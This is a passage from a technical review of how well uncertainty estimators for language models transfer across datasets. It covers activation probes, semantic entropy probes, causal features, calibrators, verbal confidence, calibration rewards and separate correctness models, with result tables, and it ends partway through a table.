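Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used supplied answers in *The Confidence Manifold*, which studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their datasets were TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life), FEVER (claims to check) and HaluEval (right answers paired with false ones that a language model wrote).

Probes trained on a single dataset had AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on other datasets. Training on multiple datasets jointly raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. All the smaller models were base models, so it isn't clear whether size or instruction tuning made the difference.

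Cho and colleagues describe the joint-training result as a leave-one-out test, but they refer only to "three datasets" and don't state which datasets each run excludes. This matters because SciQ and CommonsenseQA are much more similar to each other than to HaluEval, so a probe trained on one might transfer fairly easily to the other.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The main results give an average of 0.53 for single-dataset transfer in Qwen2 1.5B, but the appendix scores for the same model average 0.65 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The table gives appendix scores for probes trained on TruthfulQA, with the scores of probes trained on the target dataset in brackets:

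| Model | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 (0.95) | 0.68 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.93) | 0.24 (0.98) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.61 (0.88) | 0.57 (0.82) | 0.76 (0.90) | 0.33 (0.99) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.72) | 0.68 (0.88) | 0.18 (0.99) |
| GPT-2 | 0.54 (0.58) | 0.48 (0.55) | 0.51 (0.84) | 0.27 (0.98) |

#### Reversed rankings on HaluEval

An AUROC of 0.18 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe detected something strongly related to the labels, but the relationship was the reverse of the one expected. Cho and colleagues suggest that HaluEval's structure is fundamentally different from that of a test of factual accuracy.

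The GPT-2 scores suggest that HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in some obvious feature, such as style. A probe on GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, could barely separate right from wrong answers to science questions, but the same kind of probe was almost perfect on HaluEval. GPT-2 can't contain enough extra knowledge about HaluEval's questions to explain that gap. If the feature is more common in right answers in TruthfulQA and in wrong answers in HaluEval, a probe that learned it from TruthfulQA will rank HaluEval's answers backwards. Length alone is unlikely to be the feature, since it barely predicts correctness on TruthfulQA.

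The angle between the probes would not have predicted AUROCs this low. Cho and colleagues report an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions. In the simplified model of two round clouds used earlier for Azizian and colleagues' results, a cosine of −0.08 would lower an AUROC of 0.98 to about 0.43, not to the observed 0.18 or 0.24. The plain cosine is misleading here, probably because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

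#### Using fewer dimensions

Cho and colleagues also reduced the activations to a few dimensions before fitting a probe. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions in the activations that covary most with the labels. On TruthfulQA, every model did best with two to eight dimensions. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, but the drop was only about 0.01 for Qwen2.5 14B.

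Within this small space, a trained classifier was unnecessary. It was enough to compare an activation *x* with the average for correct answers, *μ*<sub>c</sub>, and the average for incorrect ones, *μ*<sub>i</sub>:

$$\text{confidence}(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_c\rVert}+e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert}}$$

This did about as well as logistic regression, so the two groups of activations differ mainly in where they are centred rather than in their shape.

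The reduction also helped with transfer. In one experiment on Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA using either all 3,584 numbers or five dimensions. With five, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. The training data was the same, so part of the original failure must have come from fitting thousands of weights to a small training set. Reducing the dimensions is easier than collecting more data, but the probe still scored well below probes trained on each target.

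A few dimensions are also enough on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, but Cho and colleagues refit the reduction on each dataset, so the dimensions may differ from one to the next. That would be consistent with the poor transfer between them.

#### Steering and erasure

If a probe's direction only correlates with correctness, changing the activations along it shouldn't make answers more or less accurate. Cho and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Qwen2 7B's error rate on TruthfulQA changed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push towards "incorrect" and the strongest towards "correct". Steering along random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one point. Across six models, the effect of steering along the probe's direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

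This is decent evidence that the direction affects what the model writes. However, Cho and colleagues scored each answer by how many words it shared with TruthfulQA's lists of right and wrong answers, so pushing the model towards the style of the right answers could also have improved its score. They also tested steering only on the dataset that supplied the direction, so the direction might not affect answers to other kinds of questions, such as arithmetic.

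The erasure results are harder to interpret because two methods gave different results. One removed a direction chosen to hide correctness from linear classifiers, and AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. The other found a predictive direction, removed it and repeated the process 32 times, but AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.75 in the three larger models. Information about correctness therefore seems to be spread over more directions than the first result implies.

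Cho and colleagues also found that at most five dimensions have a causal role. They swapped parts of the activations between right and wrong answers and checked whether a classifier's prediction flipped. The classifier worked on stored activations, so the test doesn't show how many dimensions the language model itself uses.

### Supplied answers and the model's own

Joint training worked much better for Liu et al. and Cho et al. than for Azizian et al., whose probes trained on six-task mixtures performed well below probes trained on the target task. One major difference is that Azizian et al. graded answers the models had written themselves.

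Cho and colleagues measured the effect of this difference for Qwen2 7B on CommonsenseQA. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own answers, using the same subspace for both.

For example, suppose a model answers 80% of five-option questions correctly, and a probe detects only whether an answer is the one the model would have picked. If researchers supply the right answer, the probe labels it correct 80% of the time. If they supply one of the four wrong options at random, the probe labels that option correct 5% of the time. These rates give an AUROC of 0.875. But the model's own answers are always the ones it would have picked, so the probe labels all of them correct and its AUROC on them is 0.5.

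A probe that detects whether a supplied answer matches the one the model would have given could transfer very well between datasets of supplied answers, because a match can mean the same thing for a science question and a claim about a film. Joint training would help find such a probe, but the probe would still be useless as a confidence estimator for the model's own answers.

Some evidence suggests that the real probes work partly this way. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether supplied answers were correct, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, about the same as their detector's. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance, while the detector's was 0.93. The detector must have used something other than the model's stated verdict on that dataset, though this could be a cue specific to TruthfulQA.

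The two sets of experiments also differ in that Azizian and colleagues included multi-step word problems and compared every mixture with a probe trained on the target. Liu and colleagues' joint training also does worse than a probe trained on the target, averaging 69% against 79%. Joint training can sometimes help with a model's own answers. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on four tasks instead of one, its AUROC on GSM8K rose, although they changed the whole model in training.

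### Predicting disagreement instead of correctness

A probe doesn't have to learn from graded answers. It can instead learn to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers disagree in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The method is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

$$SE=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*. Another language model decides which answers belong together by checking whether each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer.

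Semantic entropy is 0.33 if nine of ten sampled answers name Canberra and one names Sydney, and 1.03 if the answers split five, three and two among three cities. A model that gives scattered answers is probably guessing, so high semantic entropy tends to go with errors.

Sampling and comparing many answers is slow. A semantic entropy probe avoids this by predicting from the activations whether semantic entropy will be high or low. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced these probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* and reported that they generalise better to new data than probes trained on correctness.

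One possible reason is that disagreement depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on the world and on how each dataset grades answers. A probe trained on correctness can learn, for example, which trivia subjects have unreliable answer keys, but this information would not help a probe predict disagreement.

Training on semantic entropy also removes the need for correct answers, so someone with a few thousand unlabeled questions from a new task can train a probe on that task directly. In practice, this may matter more than better transfer.

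There is a price on familiar data. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, compared the methods on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 32 samples per question. Both kinds of probe used only the question. The average in-distribution AUROCs were:

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from sampled answers | 0.804 | 0.663 |
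| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic self-distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The correctness probe was slightly better than the semantic entropy probe on TriviaQA and clearly better on MMLU. Semantic entropy itself did much worse on MMLU than on TriviaQA, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly would have had an AUROC of only 0.66 on MMLU.

#### Predicting the whole spread of answers

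The last row of the table is Phillips and colleagues' own method. It uses an embedding model to turn each of the 32 answers into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. A small network then reads the language model's activations at the end of the question and predicts a probability distribution *q* over these vectors, built from up to ten overlapping normal distributions. The uncertainty score is a form of entropy with an exact formula for such mixtures:

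$$H_2=-\log\int q(z)^2\,dz$$

The score is high when the predicted answers are spread out and low when they are concentrated. Like a semantic entropy probe, the network is trained without graded answers.

Phillips and colleagues tested transfer in three of the models by training on one dataset and testing on the other:

| Model | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on MMLU | Trained on MMLU | Trained on MMLU, tested on TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA |
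|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.595 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.574 | 0.638 | 0.663 | 0.737 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.595 | 0.635 | 0.717 | 0.748 |

The average transfer gap was 0.05 on MMLU and 0.04 on TriviaQA. Phillips and colleagues describe this gap as limited, but the AUROC scores were not far above the chance level of 0.5 even without transfer. The transferred networks kept about 80% of the margin above chance on TriviaQA and just over 60% on MMLU.

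The change of task was also fairly mild. Phillips and colleagues used a version of MMLU without the answer options, so both datasets asked for short free-form answers. They did not test how much correctness probes degrade under the same change, so the small gap doesn't show that disagreement is the better target for transfer.

#### Confident mistakes

Disagreement among a model's answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all 32 answers repeat the same misconception, semantic entropy is zero. Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which has many questions that tend to produce such errors.

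A probe trained on disagreement has the same problem, though perhaps in a milder form. Phillips and colleagues suggest that their network smooths over the zeros because it gives similar scores to questions with similar activations. A question that the model always gets wrong can then receive a higher score if the model's answers to similar questions disagree. This may be why their method detected errors on TriviaQA slightly better than a direct measure of the spread of the 32 answer vectors.

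### Reading features with a causal role

Many activations predict correctness on the training data, but the model may use only some of them to produce its answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) argues that only the ones it uses are likely to remain reliable predictors when the inputs change.

The method starts with a simple algorithm for the task. In one task, Llama 3 8B Instruct has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers yes if both are true. The results of the two checks are the causal variables.

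Researchers next look for where the model stores each variable. They run the model on two prompts, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the price in the first prompt is within both limits and the price in the second is too high. Copying the result of the upper-limit check from the second run into the first should then change the first answer from "yes" to "no". An optimisation procedure searches for the small subspace in which these swaps work most often.

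Huang and colleagues used these subspaces in three ways:

- They trained an ordinary correctness probe on the subspace.
- They trained a classifier to read the variable's value, and used its confidence in the most likely value as the score. If an activation falls between two values, the model may not have computed the variable properly.
- In counterfactual simulation, they copied the variable from a new prompt into the model's runs on several familiar prompts. If the outputs are what the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly.

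Counterfactual simulation averages over the familiar prompts so that the result depends on the variable *V* and not on everything else in the prompt, *B*:

$$P(Y\mid V)=\mathbb{E}_B\left[P(Y\mid V,B)\right]$$

It needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps on tasks where the model rarely fails. But it has to run the model again for every familiar prompt, so it is much slower than a probe.

Huang and colleagues fitted each method on normal prompts for a task and tested it on altered prompts. The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten alterations. Its second column is for the best of several confidence scores computed from output probabilities. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the fact task, it has to give facts about things such as cities.

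| Task and change | Output confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Probe on causal subspace | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
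| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction following, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes. The two probes have the same kind of target and differ only in their inputs, so comparing them is more informative about the choice of features. On the price task, both had an in-distribution AUROC of 0.955, but the causal probe did better after the currency format changed. For names and facts, it kept an advantage of 0.06 to 0.20. The probes did not really differ on MMLU or instruction following, where they were already equal on normal prompts.

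The method works best on tasks whose solutions researchers understand well. On normal MMLU questions, the causal features did no better than output probabilities. Huang and colleagues point out that MMLU's subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm can describe only a small part of how the model answers them.

None of these tests moves an estimator to a different task, because the altered prompts change the language, wording or examples but keep the same algorithm. A subspace that stores whether a price is below a limit has no obvious meaning for a trivia question, so each new task needs its own algorithm and its own search. Causal features are therefore a promising way to protect an estimator from changes in how people ask a question, but they do not replace graded answers on an unfamiliar task.

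## Fine-tuned uncertainty predictors and separate calibrator models

Most of the estimators so far are small classifiers that read fixed activations. Making the classifier bigger doesn't seem to help much by itself, since the mixture of 16 networks that Azizian and colleagues trained did no better on new tasks than a linear probe. Two other approaches are to fine-tune the language model that produces the activations, or to have a second language model judge the answer using its knowledge of the subject. Both have far more capacity than a linear probe, which could help them find a signal that tasks share or just memorise quirks of the training data.

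### Preparing for an unknown dataset

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on SQuAD and tried to predict when it should decline to answer. Like a typical model of the time, it answered by picking out a few words from a passage. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a dataset that was new to the system.

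Their calibrator was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) with only seven inputs: the passage length, the answer length, and the model's five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, which was always different from the new dataset in the test. Five datasets besides SQuAD gave them 20 combinations of second and new dataset.

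The table gives the average share of questions that the system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%:

| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the model also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
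| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

About two-thirds of the improvement at 80% accuracy came from using a calibrator at all, and the rest came from the second dataset. That dataset was also more useful for training the calibrator than for training the question-answering model.

The calibrator seems to have mostly corrected for differences between datasets in how accurate the model was at a given probability. When the model's highest probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets, so a single cut-off accepted too many answers to the unfamiliar questions. Passage length helps tell the datasets apart because it differs a lot between them, and removing it from the calibrator's inputs reduced the share of questions answered from 56.1% to 51.7%. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all came from the new dataset,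 the calibrator had almost no advantage over the model's own probability. There is therefore little evidence that it had learned to rank answers better within an unfamiliar dataset.

The choice of second dataset also mattered. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages, helped each other the most. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because its questions require combining several facts.

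Some of the apparent mistakes were grading errors. Kamath and colleagues read 100 cases in which a calibrator trained with news questions had confidently accepted a TriviaQA answer that was marked wrong. In 62 of them, the answer was a valid alternative or differed slightly from the official wording.

A follow-up, *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (2021), gave the calibrator embeddings of the question and passage, along with paraphrased inputs. It reports noticeable gains under domain shift, so the seven original inputs probably left out useful information.

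### Confidence in the model's own words

A language model can also learn to write its confidence after its answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic. They divided addition and subtraction problems into about 100 types, using features such as the number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. If it got 61% of a type right, they used "61%" as the target confidence for every training problem of that type.

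They then tested the model on two new sets of problems. Multiply-divide has harder arithmetic, such as finding remainders. Multi-answer has questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The Multi-answer questions were much easier for GPT-3 than the training problems, with a median accuracy across question types of 65%, compared with 21% in training.

The table compares the stated confidence with three alternatives. One is GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict "True" or "False" after each answer, much like a trained P(True). Another is a constant, the single confidence that worked best on the training set. Calibration error here is ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

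| Confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Fine-tuned probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

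Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalises reasonably well to both Multi-answer and Multiply-divide. The Multi-answer results support this, since stated confidence adapted better than the alternatives, although it was underconfident. On Multiply-divide, however, it did no better than the constant baseline, and the untrained answer probability did best.

A harder test, as with Yang and colleagues' probes, is to compare it with a constant equal to the model's accuracy *m* on the test set. Any constant *k* has a Brier score of

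$$m(1-m)+(m-k)^2$$

and a calibration error of |*m* − *k*|. Subtracting the square of the constant's calibration error from its Brier score leaves *m*(1 − *m*), the score of the ideal constant. This is about 0.244 for Multi-answer and 0.146 for Multiply-divide. The stated confidence beat the first narrowly and lost to the second.

Even this result is uncertain, because a second comparison reversed both outcomes, with Brier scores of 0.290 and 0.127 for the fine-tuned model's stated confidence. The second comparison did include a linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings, which did slightly worse than fine-tuning on both sets, scoring 0.312 and 0.140. A logistic regression that used only obvious features, such as the operation and the number of digits, scored 0.297 and 0.177, which is almost as good as fine-tuning on Multi-answer.

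Lin and colleagues also found that putting 50 examples in the prompt calibrated GPT-3 almost as well as fine-tuning did. Fifty examples can't cover all the types of problem, so the researchers take this result as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had features related to its accuracy.

#### Rewarding honest confidence

Averages for whole types of problem are crude labels, since they give an easy multiplication like 10 × 10 the same confidence as 87 × 94. Lin and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning would be a more principled method. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, later used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q*. Its reward is

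$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score.

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated but gets a reward of zero.

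Not every measure of calibration would work in place of the Brier score. With log loss, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them, then tested it on TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and CommonsenseQA. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a reward for correct answers only and estimated confidence in its answers in several ways. The strongest alternative they report is a separate 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with log loss to predict whether those answers were right.

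| Confidence | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: six others | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: six others | Brier: six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Separate fine-tuned model | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
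| Stated, with calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The fine-tuned model ranked answers better than the linear probe did, but it lost half of its margin above chance on the new tasks. Its greater capacity made it a better estimator initially but did not make its ranking especially robust to the change of task.

The model trained with the calibration reward kept almost all of its ranking ability, but its calibration became much worse, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21. It averaged 56.2% accuracy on the six datasets, so a constant confidence of 0.562 would have had a Brier score of 0.246. The model's Brier score of 0.21 is better than that, while the separate model's score of 0.27 is worse than the equivalent constant's. A different constant for each dataset would be harder to beat, because accuracy tends to differ greatly between datasets like SimpleQA and GSM8K.

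Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons for the better transfer. The model reasons in writing about its uncertainty. Its confidence has to keep adapting during training as its answers improve. Finally, the same model produces both the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on the representations behind the answer. The last reason would be the most relevant to a general confidence signal, but the comparison in the table doesn't separate it from the other two. The two copies of Qwen also gave different answers, so the estimators weren't judging exactly the same mistakes.

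Among the models trained on mathematics instead, the one that first learned from 500 written analyses of uncertainty had the best calibration, both on mathematics and on other subjects. But its accuracy on other subjects fell significantly. Damani and colleagues think the extra step may have made it forget some of what it had learned before.

### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a probe and a fine-tuned predictor by training both on the same graded answers. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters answered about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, covering subjects including science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. The main test was MMLU, which was not in the training data, in both its normal multiple-choice form and an open-ended version.

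GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers, which adds some noise. On five MMLU subjects, its accuracy estimates differed from those of human graders by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Estimates made by searching for the right answer in the model's reply were off by 16.8 points.

On multiple-choice questions, the probe on frozen activations beat methods that needed no training, but on open-ended questions it did worse than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model with LoRA and asking it in words whether the answer was correct gave the best results.

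Fine-tuning can also damage calibration. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model. Without the penalty, ECE rose from 10.8% to 29.9%, while AUROC hardly changed (71.6% to 70.2%).

#### How many examples are enough

In Kapoor and colleagues' comparison on open-ended MMLU, 1,000 graded examples were enough to outperform both prompting the model and sampling several answers. They describe 1,000 examples as almost as valuable as 20,000, but performance kept improving with more data, though by less after about 5,000.

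It therefore took roughly a thousand examples to beat fairly weak alternatives. Those examples also came from varied benchmarks. A thousand trivia questions might not work as well on a new task, given how much variety helped the probes that Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets.

#### New subjects, formats and tasks

The training data had almost no social science questions, yet the fine-tuned predictor did about as well on MMLU's social science subjects as on the others. This fits the earlier evidence that a change of subject does relatively little harm when the training data is varied.

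Kapoor and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating answer format. They trained estimators on MMLU with the answer options and tested them without, then did it the other way around. The model fine-tuned with a written question did almost as well on the new format as on the one it was trained on. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended answers was harder than the reverse. In that direction, the probe did not transfer well, but the fine-tuned model did, and it even beat a probe trained on open-ended answers.

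This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can improve transfer as well as in-distribution performance. The change is fairly mild, though, because both versions of MMLU cover the same subjects.

The fine-tuned model may outperform the probe partly because fine-tuning teaches it to check the answer, while the probe relies more on how hard the question looks. Kapoor and colleagues tested what a predictor could learn from questions alone by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original labels. A model trained on this data did about as well as the probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. So question difficulty explains a good part, but not all, of the fine-tuned model's performance.

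Code was a much larger change, since none of the 16 benchmarks involved programming. The models tried 62 easy problems from a coding site. The table compares the fine-tuned predictor with simply asking the model whether its answer was right:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC: asking | AUROC: fine-tuned | ECE: asking | ECE: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
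| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Ranking improved by about 0.2 for every model, but calibration became slightly worse for two of the three. The Llama predictor's confidence probably averaged about 50% on problems the model almost never solved. Its AUROC is also very uncertain, because the model solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%). The Mistral results are more reliable, with 17 and 13 correct solutions, but these are still small numbers.

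### Attention as an alternative to hidden activations

Researchers can also give an estimator more capacity without changing the language model. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained uncertainty heads, small transformer networks with about 10 million parameters. Each head scores individual claims within a long answer, such as a claim about how many Grammy awards a singer has won.

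The uncertainty head's inputs include the model's attention weights, which measure how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, and the highest probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. It needs the attention weights for only the last few tokens. Unlike probes, it doesn't use the model's hidden activations.

Shelmanov and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct to write biographies and GPT-4o to split them into claims and label each one as supported or not. They trained the uncertainty head on these claims and tested it on texts about seven other subjects.

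Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well an estimator finds unsupported claims without flagging supported ones. It isn't comparable with AUROC, because a random estimator scores 0.5 on AUROC but scores the proportion of unsupported claims on this measure. The table also includes the best method based on output probabilities, which needs no training, and Azaria and Mitchell's activation classifier, trained on the same biographies.

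| Subject | Random | Output probabilities | Activation classifier | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

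The uncertainty head was clearly useful on all seven new subjects, but the activation classifier also transferred fairly well. The head's advantage over the classifier was 0.12 on biographies and averaged 0.09 on the other subjects, so the head seems to be a better estimator in general, but not especially better at transfer. The transfer gap is unknown because there are no results for heads trained only on each target subject.

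Adding six more subjects to the training data raised the scores by at most 0.02, much less than variety helped in some of the earlier experiments. The subjects are quite similar, so the head may have had little left to learn from the added ones. All the prompts are for factual text about a well-known person, thing or event, and biographies already include places, dates and works.

Shelmanov and colleagues think that hidden activations contain too much information about the subject, which makes overfitting more likely. On new biographies, a head using only attention weights and probabilities scored 0.642. Adding hidden activations lowered this to 0.589, and the heads that used activations began to overfit after one to three passes through the data. This supports the claim about overfitting, but because the result is in-distribution, it doesn't directly show that activations transfer worse.

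In another experiment, the uncertainty head and the activation classifier were trained on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B and tested on biographies in other languages. The uncertainty head scored 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, compared with 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31 for the best untrained methods. The activation classifier scored 0.33 in Chinese, below the best untrained method. The uncertainty head scored higher in Russian than in English, where it scored 0.46, but Gemma also made more mistakes in Russian, which raises even a random estimator's score from 0.13 to 0.34.

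### A separate correctness model

The estimator can be separate from the model that answers. Xiao and colleagues found that models predict other models' correctness about as well as their own, so they trained the correctness model described earlier on answers from eight models instead of one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on roughly 10,000 answers from each model, and the confidence score is the probability that the fine-tuned model replies "yes".

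Pooling the answers improved results even when the task stayed the same. On Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU answers, the pooled correctness model had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for one trained only on Llama's answers. The pooled model had eight times as much data in total, but it was still ahead, at 0.912 against 0.894, when Xiao and colleagues trained both models until they stopped improving.

Xiao and colleagues also report results on Spider, a dataset in which models turn questions into SQL database queries. They trained new correctness models on graded Spider answers and tested them on other Spider answers. The version trained on six models' answers had AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.929 for two answering models, compared with 0.838 and 0.901 for versions trained on one model's answers. The method therefore works for SQL when it has SQL training data, but the experiment doesn't show whether an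 estimator trained on MMLU's exam questions can judge a database query.

#### From MMLU to TriviaQA

The real test of transfer is the move from MMLU to TriviaQA, which appeared earlier as a case where ranking held up and calibration didn't. The table adds two more correctness models for comparison, the untrained one and the one trained on eight models' TriviaQA answers:

| Correctness model for Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC on TriviaQA | ECE on TriviaQA |
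|---|---|---|
| Untrained P(True) | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Trained on MMLU, eight models' answers | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, rescaled with 5% of TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Trained on TriviaQA, Llama's answers only | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on TriviaQA, eight models' answers | 0.905 | 0.029 |

The transferred model learned from eight models' answers, so comparing it with the one trained only on Llama's TriviaQA answers slightly favors it. The transfer gap is 0.009 when measured against the version trained on eight models' TriviaQA answers, which is still very small for a change of both dataset and answer format.

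Part of the reason may be that the correctness model can check answers against its own knowledge. If Qwen knows who wrote a book, it can spot a wrong author whether the question came from an exam or a quiz. When Xiao and colleagues showed it only the question on MMLU, AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.781. A model that relies on its own knowledge should transfer well between factual datasets, but probably less well to problems too hard for it to check. Its transfer between factual datasets is therefore weak evidence that the answering model has an internal signal of its own correctness.

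Fixing the calibration took about 700 graded answers (the 5% sample), far fewer than the roughly 10,000 needed to train a correctness model on TriviaQA from scratch. Rescaling also raised the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no predictions from 82.8% to 84.4%, the same as for the model trained on Llama's TriviaQA answers. Someone with a few hundred graded answers from a new task would probably do better to rescale an estimator that already ranks answers well than to train a new one. Checking that it ranks them well also takes some graded answers.

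Xiao and colleagues also trained a correctness model on both datasets together. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, this model had a slightly higher AUROC than the one trained on TriviaQA alone (0.910 versus 0.905), but its ECE was worse (0.046 versus 0.029).

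## Does the estimator read the model's own knowledge?

Good transfer doesn't show that an estimator uses information from inside the model it evaluates. The correctness model from Xiao and colleagues, for example, transferred well from exam questions to trivia without access to the answering model's activations.

Suppose that a model is asked for the capital of Australia and replies, "I think it's Sydney". An estimator could predict that this is wrong in four ways:

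- It could recognise that the question is hard, since many people and models confuse Sydney with the capital.
- It could know that the right answer is Canberra.
- It could pick up on the wording, because "I think" suggests doubt.
- It could read the model's internal state, such as a weak memory of the capital that the reply doesn't reveal.

An outside observer could use difficulty, answer knowledge and wording. Only the internal state would give the model an advantage in judging itself. Each pair of sources calls for a different test:

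| Sources to separate | Test |
|---|---|
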